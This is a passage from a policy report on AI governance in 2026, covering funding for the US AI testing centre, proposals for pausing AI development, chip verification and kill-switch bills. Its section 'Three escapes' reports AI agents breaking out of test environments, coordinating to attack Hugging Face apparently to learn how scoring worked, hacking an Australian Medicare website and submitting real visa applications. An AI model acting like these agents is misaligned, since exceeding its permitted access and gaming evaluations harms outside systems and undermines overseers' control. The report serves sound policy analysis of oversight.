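The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington research group, has made the most detailed estimate of what the American centre, CAISI, needs. IFP took the long list of tasks that the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI and estimated how many people each would require. The four main groups of tasks are hiring frontier expertise, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring new models, and sharing the findings. Together they would cost $52 million a year, and management, contracts and computing would bring the total to about $84 million.

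The total can be reconstructed from a few assumptions. IFP uses a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs of employment. It proposes 184 staff. It then adds 10 per cent for overheads, and on top of that 10 per cent for outside contracts and 8 per cent for computing:

184 × $195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $84 million

A minimal version of the centre, which would run basic tests and skip many secondary duties, would cost $26 million. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, before it had seen Mythos. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to this work as Britain does. That comparison is not very informative, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the country's size.

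Some of the assumptions look optimistic. IFP expects an evaluation to last many years before it needs major changes, freeing the people who wrote it for other work. But the British institute's expert-level hacking tests went from unsolved to mostly solved in about a year. If tests become outdated that quickly, the centre will have to keep writing new ones, and 184 people may not be enough to do everything on the list. The computing budget, at 8 per cent, is under $6 million a year, which is not much for a body that has to run long attempts by expensive models repeatedly.

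A bigger weakness is that IFP estimates what the tasks would cost but not what they would achieve. At the value of $10 million per life that Jones uses, the extra $69 million a year over current funding would be worthwhile, roughly speaking, if it saved about seven lives a year on average, or lowered each American's annual risk of death by one in 50 million. That is a small benefit to require of a body concerned with cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Nobody has shown that the centre would achieve it, but preventing a single disaster could justify decades of funding.

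IFP's main example of the need for money is the confusion after the release of Mythos. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank executives to an improvised meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model. A larger CAISI might have warned other agencies in advance. But an agency can lack access because nobody has arranged it, which costs almost nothing to fix. In a later report, IFP says that CAISI's independence and access to senior officials matter more than its size.

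A larger budget has broad support. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to President Trump, has recommended $50 million to $100 million a year. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July that the centre could use more resources. The committee had unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre $20 million a year and a legal basis, though the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought it needed closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources instead attributed the withdrawal to a House rule that capped the sum at $20 million. In November the centre was still operating on $10 million a year.

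### Three escapes

The incidents of 2026 are a harder test of public capacity than the evaluations, because in each incident AI agents took unauthorised actions on other people's computers.

From 11 to 13 July, unreleased OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke out of their closed environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. METR examined the records and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI did not identify its own agents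 as the likely source until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

A larger American centre would probably not have prevented this. Its agreements and the June order mainly cover models that a company is about to release, and the models involved were still inside OpenAI. IFP points out that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required the company to disclose the attack. The proposed FRONTIER Act would make developers report serious incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models in internal use. That would have made little difference, because OpenAI announced what had happened about a day after working it out.

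The useful time to intervene was before the test or in the week after it. IFP proposes placing government staff inside the companies, where they could ask in advance whether 1,200 agents were isolated. Outsiders assigned to ask this might have caught the weakness. But OpenAI's own engineers, with full access, took a week to recognise their own agents, so it would be unwise to expect much more from a few visiting officials. The companies themselves need better monitoring, and public capacity helps mainly if governments can use it to make companies install that monitoring.

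The British incident is more awkward for advocates of public testing because a public body ran the tests. In July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet during test runs by the AI Security Institute. IFP groups this with an incident that Anthropic reported and calls both less involved than OpenAI's. The British institute is the best-funded body of its kind, so staff shortages alone are unlikely to explain the incident.

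The July runs show that government evaluation carries a risk of its own, though Winter and Bullock treat money as its main cost. To learn whether an agent will misbehave, the institute has to give it tools, a goal and often reduced safeguards, and each additional run is another chance for the agent to reach real systems. Microbiologists face the same problem when they grow a dangerous virus to study it, and the early rules for genetic engineering required more secure laboratories for more dangerous experiments. An AI institute that doubles its testing should expect more accidents unless it also spends more on containment. Someone outside the institute should also judge whether that containment is good enough.

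In the third incident, an OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach came to light in September. OpenAI told the government weeks after learning of it.

Of the three cases, a change in the law would most plausibly have helped in this one. A strict reporting deadline would have given Australian officials those weeks to inspect their systems and close the hole, but only if the report reached them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would report to the American Commerce Department, and Australia would hear only if somebody there passed the news on. Britain and the United States have an agreement to share research and test results, but a country without one depends on American officials thinking to warn it. A channel for urgent warnings between governments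 costs very little compared with a testing laboratory, and this case suggests that governments should set one up early.

Better testing would have helped less than ordinary computer security. The model escaped during training, before any government would normally have seen it, and the people who ran the website were best placed to notice. Ordinary security is the kind of resilience that Kapoor and Narayanan recommend, and it would have worked whether the intruder was an AI agent or a criminal.

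Britain drew a similar conclusion after the summer. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilot schemes had used AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, and that ministers planned to extend them. The October budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, and £70 million for a centre that looks for exposed systems. Nearly all of this came after the incidents, which fits the habit of funding disaster relief more readily than preparation. Britain's AI institute, which could explain to ministers what had happened, was one of the few parts funded beforehand.

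### Dependence on the companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety still rely entirely on tests run by the companies or by outside testers they choose. The British results on Mythos and Astra show that "entirely" is too strong, but both institutes test models only with the developer's permission.

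So far the developers have had good reasons to agree to testing. They get skilled testing for free, and a government's involvement reassures customers. OpenAI has gone further and called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that business interests are part of the reason, since mandatory reviews would be easier for large companies than for small ones and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. Whatever OpenAI's motive, its support makes it harder for others to argue that mandatory testing would be too heavy a burden.

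Companies' goodwill is least reliable when the news is bad for them, as the delay in telling Australia shows. The 30-day review in Washington also depends on goodwill, but it may be less voluntary than it looks because the government helps choose which partners get early access to a model. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that officials could use this role against companies that have fallen out with the administration. A clear legal duty that applied equally to all companies would reduce that discretion.

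Public bodies also rely on the companies for the models they use in their own work. Britain is spending £165 million on a biosecurity programme announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits presumably cost the companies much less than that, but a minister deciding whether to penalise one of them will know that the programme depends on its help.

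CAISI also has to compete with industry for staff. Kratsios told the House committee that the people who can test advanced models could easily earn more in industry, and he wanted the centre to offer short "tours of duty" instead of careers. The Associated Press reports that the centre has lost people, though a year of changing directors and disputed publications may explain the departures just as well as pay does. However, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, became the centre's head of AI safety, and Transformer describes its small technical team as among the strongest in Washington.

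Staff who come for two years bring recent knowledge of how the companies work, which a career official would struggle to get. They may also go easy on a past or future employer. Governments usually handle this with waiting periods and by keeping staff away from the models of companies they have an interest in. These rules further shrink the pool of specialists, and a centre with a few dozen may have nobody left to test a particular model.

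Political suspicion of former AI company staff shrinks the pool of qualified candidates most. According to Transformer, the White House removed Burns partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, where he had worked. Very few people have experience building frontier models without having worked for a company that builds them, so a government that rules out former company staff will find it hard to hire anyone with that experience, even with IFP's $84 million.

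## Tools for slowing or halting AI development

In late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

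### The letter and its signatories

The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. Society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain if both held back, but each does better individually by pressing on.

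*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list of signatories saved by a GitHub user on 28 July, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By August there were more than 1,300. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces an early tally, based on LinkedIn's staff numbers, in which about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

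Those percentages are weak evidence of what most employees think, but the signatories include senior figures such as Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, who proposed private regulators for AI and now works at OpenAI, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies.

Because the request was only for the ability to slow down, people who disagree about whether to use it could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague who signed was against stopping. Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Mowshowitz gave a more practical reason for preparing. He thought the existing tools were too poor for a good slowdown, and that nobody would have time to build better ones once the need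 was urgent.

### An off switch and a draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had asked for a similar capacity a year earlier, in much more alarming terms. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call it an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide. They want an eventual halt because they expect superintelligence built on the present course to lead to human extinction by default. But they argue that people who doubt this should still want humanity to be able to stop.

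The switch would have several levels, since criminals misusing a model might require a different response from a model acting on its own. Much of the design is missing, and Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions, including whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow, who should control the switch, and how many false alarms are acceptable for each danger caught in time.

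MIRI then published a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with limits based on training compute:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
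| Less than 10^22 | Unrestricted |

The proposed ban on training would start at a tenth of the compute at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and it would have covered DeepSeek's V3. People could go on using existing models. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility.

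At the efficiency implied by DeepSeek's reported figures for V3, reaching the banned level of 10^24 operations would take roughly 960,000 chip hours. That is almost seven years for 16 hidden chips, 40 days for 1,000, and four days for 10,000.

The agreement also restricts research, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train a model to have it without supervision. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, as IFP thinks possible, this would take only two years. Governments would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work aimed at the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the relevant skills. Scher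 and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but consider it unavoidable.

One argument against waiting to halt AI development later is that a halt becomes harder to enforce. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors have to control every copy in use as well as all new training. More chips will have spread by then, and states may have built secret facilities. If so, the longer governments wait, the longer a working halt will take to prepare, which strengthens the case for starting early.

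Scher and colleagues admit that no government is ready to sign the agreement they propose, and they suggest beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

### What a slowdown would need

The main estimates of lead time come from people who want these tools to exist. Scher and Thiergart wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Baker, Kulp and colleagues interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The paper had not yet gone through formal peer review.

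| Requirement | Readiness | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips in known data centres | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews | Need relatively little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| One type of tamper-proof monitor fitted to existing chips | Less than two years to design and test, plus time to install | Scher and Thiergart |
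| Technical checks that a hostile state could not evade | Need substantial further research | Baker and colleagues |
| A secure data centre for running models | Possible with existing hardware | RAND, quoted by IFP |
| Agreed triggers | An open research question | Barnett and Scher |

The third and fourth rows conflict less than they seem to, because even if engineers had a monitor working in two years, which they might, governments would still have to find out whether a foreign intelligence agency could defeat it.

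**Finding the chips.** The research group Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Epoch has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, but has located only 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. It looked only for large sites and used public sources, so an intelligence agency could do better.

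Satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A site just below that size could reach the level of training compute that MIRI proposes to ban in about four days. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. This is feasible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, the search for hidden existing chips will fail first, while tracking of new chips will keep working.

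Tracking AI chips gets harder to introduce with every batch that leaves the factory unrecorded. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one tracking method that would already help enforce export controls. A chip answers signals from trusted servers at known locations, and the servers time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds proves the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A thief who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its reply from somewhere else, so the method depends on tamper-proof hardware.

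A data centre could log the work its chips do, and inspectors would use the log to calculate whether the unexplained chip hours are enough for a violation. Suppose a centre with 10,000 chips can account for 95 per cent of its 7.2 million chip hours each month. At V3's efficiency, the other 360,000 hours a month would be enough to train a banned model in less than three months.

Inspectors could check a data centre's log of its computing work by rerunning a sample of that work or by comparing the log with the centre's electricity use. Training a model on thousands of chips at once produces large, synchronised peaks in power use. Answering customers' questions usually does not, though a dishonest operator might disguise training as this kind of work.

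Engineers could also limit what the chips can do by connecting 128 of them closely to one another but giving the group only a slow link to the outside. The group could still send text to users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

Inspectors need secure places to test AI models, because no company or state will hand its most valuable model to a rival's inspectors. Rerunning another country's work requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak it, and Scher and Thiergart list such centres among the things governments must start early. RAND estimates, in figures quoted by IFP, that a trial centre secure enough to protect models from theft would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a full-scale version $277 million to $345 million. IFP points out that verification can conflict with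 security, because the devices that let outsiders check a data centre also give spies more ways into it.

**Inspectors.** *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. The paper also cites a judgement that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits, destructive hardware tests and continuous checks for deception, is not yet feasible. IFP says barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic. Employing all 50 would cost less than $18 million a year at the rate IFP assumed for CAISI staff, about $350,000 each, while the preparatory body for the nuclear test ban has a budget nearly eight times that.

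IFP's examples of triggers include an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption method, and a series of incidents that together cause a set amount of harm. The first might come early enough to act on, but the second depends on damage that has already happened, so it is unsuitable for an existential risk.

Governments could attempt a crude halt fairly soon by sending inspectors into the known data centres and switching off the power where the inspectors remained in doubt. They cannot yet stop one dangerous kind of work and leave the rest running. IFP warns that, without better verification, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing". The main benefit of building the tools early may be to give governments a milder option than a shutdown.

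### The Institute for Progress and its tests

IFP responded to the letter in August 2026 with a report on automated AI research. IFP thought the signatories' claim that automation is close was uncertain but supported by evidence, and was less sure that automation would speed up progress. Anthropic's tests suggested that progress had sped up starting with its Mythos models, while Epoch's independent measurements showed no acceleration by August.

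IFP also called "pacing" vague, because the word could cover many policies, some of which would delay medical and economic benefits. It proposed limiting the term to a policy in which experts define which kinds of automated research are too risky, and companies that do such research have incentives to move staff and chips to safety work or useful products. Under this policy, AI might still improve much faster than it does today.

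In the meantime, IFP would take only measures that meet five criteria:

1. They target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
2. They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
3. They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely.
4. They do not systematically put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
5. They do not create a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused.

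The third criterion is close to the definition of a low-regret measure, and the other four deal with harms that even an inexpensive measure can cause.

One of IFP's 23 recommendations is an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry, because no organisation is currently responsible for making verification tools ready for use. The consortium would give researchers access to expensive hardware, fund technical teams and run competitions. In the most ambitious competition, teams would run real AI work on small clusters under mock agreements. They could win prizes by cheating undetected or by proving that another team had cheated. The competition would resemble the trials that seismologists held before the nuclear test ban, but with teams competing against each other.

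The consortium would also arrange construction of a data centre whose work outsiders can verify, to show that the separate tools function together at a reasonable cost. IFP also recommends that the United States tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment, and it supports the MATCH Act, a bill that would extend controls on an important class of lithography machines to the whole of China. The two recommendations differ greatly in how well they meet IFP's own criteria.

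| Criterion | Verifiable data centre | Tighter equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| Targets only dangerous development | Passes, since it restricts nobody | Fails, since the machines also make chips for ordinary products |
| Does not slow the spread of existing AI | Passes | Fails in China |
| Worthwhile if the risk proves unlikely | Probably passes | Depends on the value of an American lead |
| Does not penalise caution | Passes | Doubtful, since it would affect cautious Chinese companies too |
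| Unlikely to be misused | Passes if the designs are open | Doubtful |

The data centre is a good low-regret measure. Even if automated research turned out to be harmless, companies could use the same methods to prove to one another that they were following a shared security rule. The main risk is that the largest companies would help design checks that might later bind their smaller competitors. IFP also accepts that American leadership might make other governments trust the technology less, but it considers speed more important.

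The equipment controls fail at least two of the criteria. IFP argues that selling chips to China leaves fewer for American users. That is a fair point about finished chips while supply is short, but it does not apply to machines that would let China make more chips. The fifth criterion is doubtful because the Commerce Department already has broad powers over exports and used them in June against two of Anthropic's models.

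IFP's better argument for the controls is strategic. IFP estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months and thinks several policies together might extend that lead to more than two years, which would give American companies time to be careful. Concentrating chips in fewer countries would also make them easier to track. These may be good reasons, but they depend on a contested view of how China would respond, so the controls are a gamble rather than a low-regret measure.

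### Promises to pause

Companies could also promise to stop without waiting for any of these tools. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety rules, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version without that pledge took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

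A company is most tempted to cut corners in a close race, so the change removed the promise where it would have mattered most. Anthropic could reasonably say that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone less careful, and the July letter makes the same argument. But this means that such a pledge restrains a company only as long as the company is willing to leave it in place.

Both leading companies nevertheless paused some of their work within months. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some riskier training for several weeks and halted outside hacking tests, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

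OpenAI paused training again in September. AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) reported that the company would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

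These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay without a law, and that stopping is technically quick, though convincing a rival that one has stopped is slow. But the circumstances favoured pausing. OpenAI and Anthropic paused after their own models had broken into other people's systems, when another incident could have driven away customers or brought lawsuits. Each company also chose what to stop and when it was safe to restart. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a danger that everyone shares, where a company that pauses bears all the losses and its competitors get much of the benefit.

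Governments can use the law to make a company withdraw a finished product that is earning money, though this does not ensure that officials choose the right product. Fortune (2026) reports that, under government pressure, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

In September Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026). Such evaluators could at least confirm that a pause was real, though they would still be there by the companies' invitation.

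### The United States and China

IFP recommended that the US government use its talks with China to compare guidelines for automated research and discuss which verification tools each side might accept. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

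This is a beginning on roughly the scale of the seismologists' first meetings in 1976, and neither arrangement limits what anyone may build. President Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (September 2026). A government can prepare tools it doesn't intend to use, but money and staff are harder to find when the president publicly rejects slowing down. IFP's plan tries to avoid this problem by relying partly on philanthropists, donated hardware and a National Science Foundation programme that already has $1.5 billion to spend over ten years on many kinds of research.

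Even a signed agreement might not last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers. Cooperation can hold if the monitoring needed to deter cheating burdens neither country more than cooperation benefits it. But if both keep building data centres during the pause, a secret project has more compute each month and needs less time to reach the capability level at which development was paused, so the other country has less time to notice and respond. For example, doubling the project's compute might cut a year's work to six months.

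In one of Gan's examples, cooperation can last until month 18.9. That figure depends on the assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible and suggests that a long pause would need either limits on new chips or monitoring that keeps getting faster.

### Objections to building the tools

Engineers may be building tools for the wrong kind of AI. Most of the proposals assume that a dangerous model needs thousands of specialised chips, and Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would fail if a method that needs far fewer succeeded. A more immediate problem is that the July letter is about automated research, much of which consists of running existing models, while the best-developed proposals are designed to detect large training runs. A data centre with slow outside links could still run a great many automated researchers, even though it could not train a frontier model. IFP also suggests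 testing harder rules, such as allowing a type of training only for safety purposes, but admits that compliance with that rule may be impossible to verify.

This is a good reason not to build one narrow check into every new chip, where it would stay for the life of the hardware. It is less of a problem for chip registries, inspectors, secure data centres and test clusters, which would help govern any AI that depends on large amounts of computing.

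The same tools could help a government spy on its citizens or competitors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that others could misuse verification methods, and that published research might help cheats evade them. Baker and colleagues propose several protections. Verification would apply only to work that uses thousands of chips for months, devices would reveal as little as possible about that work, and several parties would have to approve any use of a tool that can shut chips down.

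Those protections work better for checks on hardware than for checks on people. MIRI's plan requires governments to watch researchers for years, and a state that already jails its critics would readily misuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could give between one and ten people unrivalled power, which would be a greater threat to freedom. Only someone who expects superintelligence soon will find that persuasive. Barnett and Scher themselves rate the risk that their preferred course would lock in a bad political order as medium. A government can track chips without surveilling researchers, and it should have to justify the surveillance separately.

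A third worry is that having the tools will make a harmful slowdown more likely. The reaction to the letter gives some support to the concern that a request for options will turn into a request for action. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* noted that the signatories had not called for a stop or a pause, but CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the letter as a demand for one. A week later, a congressman's press statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (Gottheimer, 2026), combined support for the letter with a call for mandatory rules.

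IFP answers that frightened politicians will act anyway, with worse tools. Fourteen American states were considering moratoriums on data centres, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones. Those measures would block hospitals' use of AI along with dangerous research. Better tools might let governments replace such bans with narrower limits, but they might also make limits so convenient that governments impose them more often. If a narrow slowdown does a fifth of the damage of a broad one, governments would have to order more than five times as many to do more damage in total. Nobody has evidence on how often governments would order them, so this objection remains open. It is a reason to require, before the tools are ready, that any slowdown have a trigger and an expiry date.

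The tools might also give false comfort. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised the letter for this, arguing that phrases such as "security measures" make the danger sound like an ordinary engineering problem. On verification, Baker and colleagues stress that inspectors might prove a model used less than a given amount of compute without showing that the limit made anyone safer. A country could also pass every inspection at its declared sites while training a model elsewhere.

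Hostile testing is the best protection against this, though IFP concedes that no competition will match a determined intelligence agency. Governments would also need to know the limits of whatever they build. The test-ban organisation can say its network detects explosions of 500 tons. AI inspectors would need a comparable figure for the smallest hidden group of chips they could expect to find. With satellites alone, that figure would currently be near 10,000 chips.

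## Emergency powers prepared in advance

An inspector who finds a secret data centre cannot shut it down unless a law lets an official order the shutdown. Few governments have such a law for AI. Governments without one can write it now or improvise with older laws when something goes wrong.

### The case for having the rules ready

According to Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, governments rarely invent new ways of governing in a crisis and more often quickly put into effect something that already exists. For example, an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, was drafted years before governments accepted it at Kigali in 2016. Because the draft was ready, they could agree fairly quickly once they were willing.

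Chatham House recommends similar ready-made agreements for AI. States would settle the scope, main duties and wording in advance and leave the most contentious questions, such as who bears the costs, until later. They would write the agreement in modules so they could use whichever parts suited the crisis. They would also agree on red lines, or risks they will not accept. Crossing a red line would trigger a specific procedure. For example, states would share reports if somebody used AI to design a biological weapon.

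Chatham House wants each country to have contingency powers that take effect automatically when a trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice, temporarily restrict what a system does, and alert other governments through channels set up in advance. The courts would limit these powers, and officials would have to be open about using them.

Preparing an agreement for an AI crisis is harder than the refrigerant example suggests, because the drafters have to guess what the crisis will be. With refrigerants, governments knew exactly which gases they wanted to phase down, and manufacturers had substitutes.

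Chesterman and Hall (2026) say in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that the first AI crisis may be a cyberattack, a financial shock, a biological incident or something nobody has imagined. They argue that a world that waits for this crisis before building serious international governance will already have failed. They propose an international agency that would collect evidence, support common testing standards and help governments build capacity. It would not license every model, and they do not ask for emergency powers. They make a good case for building institutions but do not say who could order a shutdown.

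Wiblin, who made the case for early capacity in 2015, later gave a more political reason for preparing in advance. In a podcast after the American elections of November 2026, he said a shocking enough incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act. But the typical legislator debating the response would know much less about AI than those who work on it now, and an angry public might welcome any measure that hurt AI companies. So he wants people to draft good laws while there is time to think.

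American history gives him some support. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. One section let investigators demand business records for terrorism inquiries, and the government later relied on it to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. Congress did not end that programme until 2015.

Some preparation requires no new power. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance that three American agencies published in October for developers who lose control of an AI agent during training or testing. Under the guidance, developers should preserve the evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, work out what the agent did and why, and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The agencies also want to hear about near misses.

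The guidance calls such an event a control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. For example, Anthropic told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Nobody had hacked or tricked the model. The guidance treats a jailbreak, in which a person deliberately gets round a model's safeguards, as a different kind of event.

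### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills in the summer of 2026 that would turn parts of this into law.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers tell the Commerce Department about dangerous abilities, breaches and incidents within seven days of discovering them | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown, and developers must keep the means to obey | In a House committee |
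| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary can suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | One of its two lead sponsors is rewriting it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Developers install a shutdown mechanism and decide for themselves when to use it | A senator blocked it in September |

The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, such as a model that can improve itself, within 48 hours (Gladewater Mirror, *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*).

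The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to refuse new requests, block accounts, reduce a model's computing power, disable a single ability or shut the model down, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order any of these measures in proportion to the danger, and the company itself would carry out the order. Covered incidents include a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, as well as unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

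Most of these triggers are well chosen, because outsiders can check whether they have occurred and several would come before any serious harm. The bill's coverage is much weaker. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it applies only if the computing used to train a system would cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A newly released model would have earned nothing in the previous year, so the newest models would be exempt unless officials counted their predecessors' income. The cost test is also close to the one in California's vetoed SB 1047, which would not have covered DeepSeek's V3.

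Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it might not have applied to the attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

A developer's switch also stops only the copies that the developer runs. It would not help with the runaway model that Mengesha and colleagues imagined. Somebody would have to compel the cloud company to stop it instead.

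The FRONTIER Act goes further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the commerce secretary could restrict a model's development and internal use as well as its release. This would cover a case like Hugging Face, but the term "imminent catastrophic risk" leaves far more to the secretary's judgement than a list of specific behaviours does.

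Senator John Kennedy's Emergency Button bill would have left the decision to companies. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul warned that the requirement was so open-ended that it could cover the software doctors use to check prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

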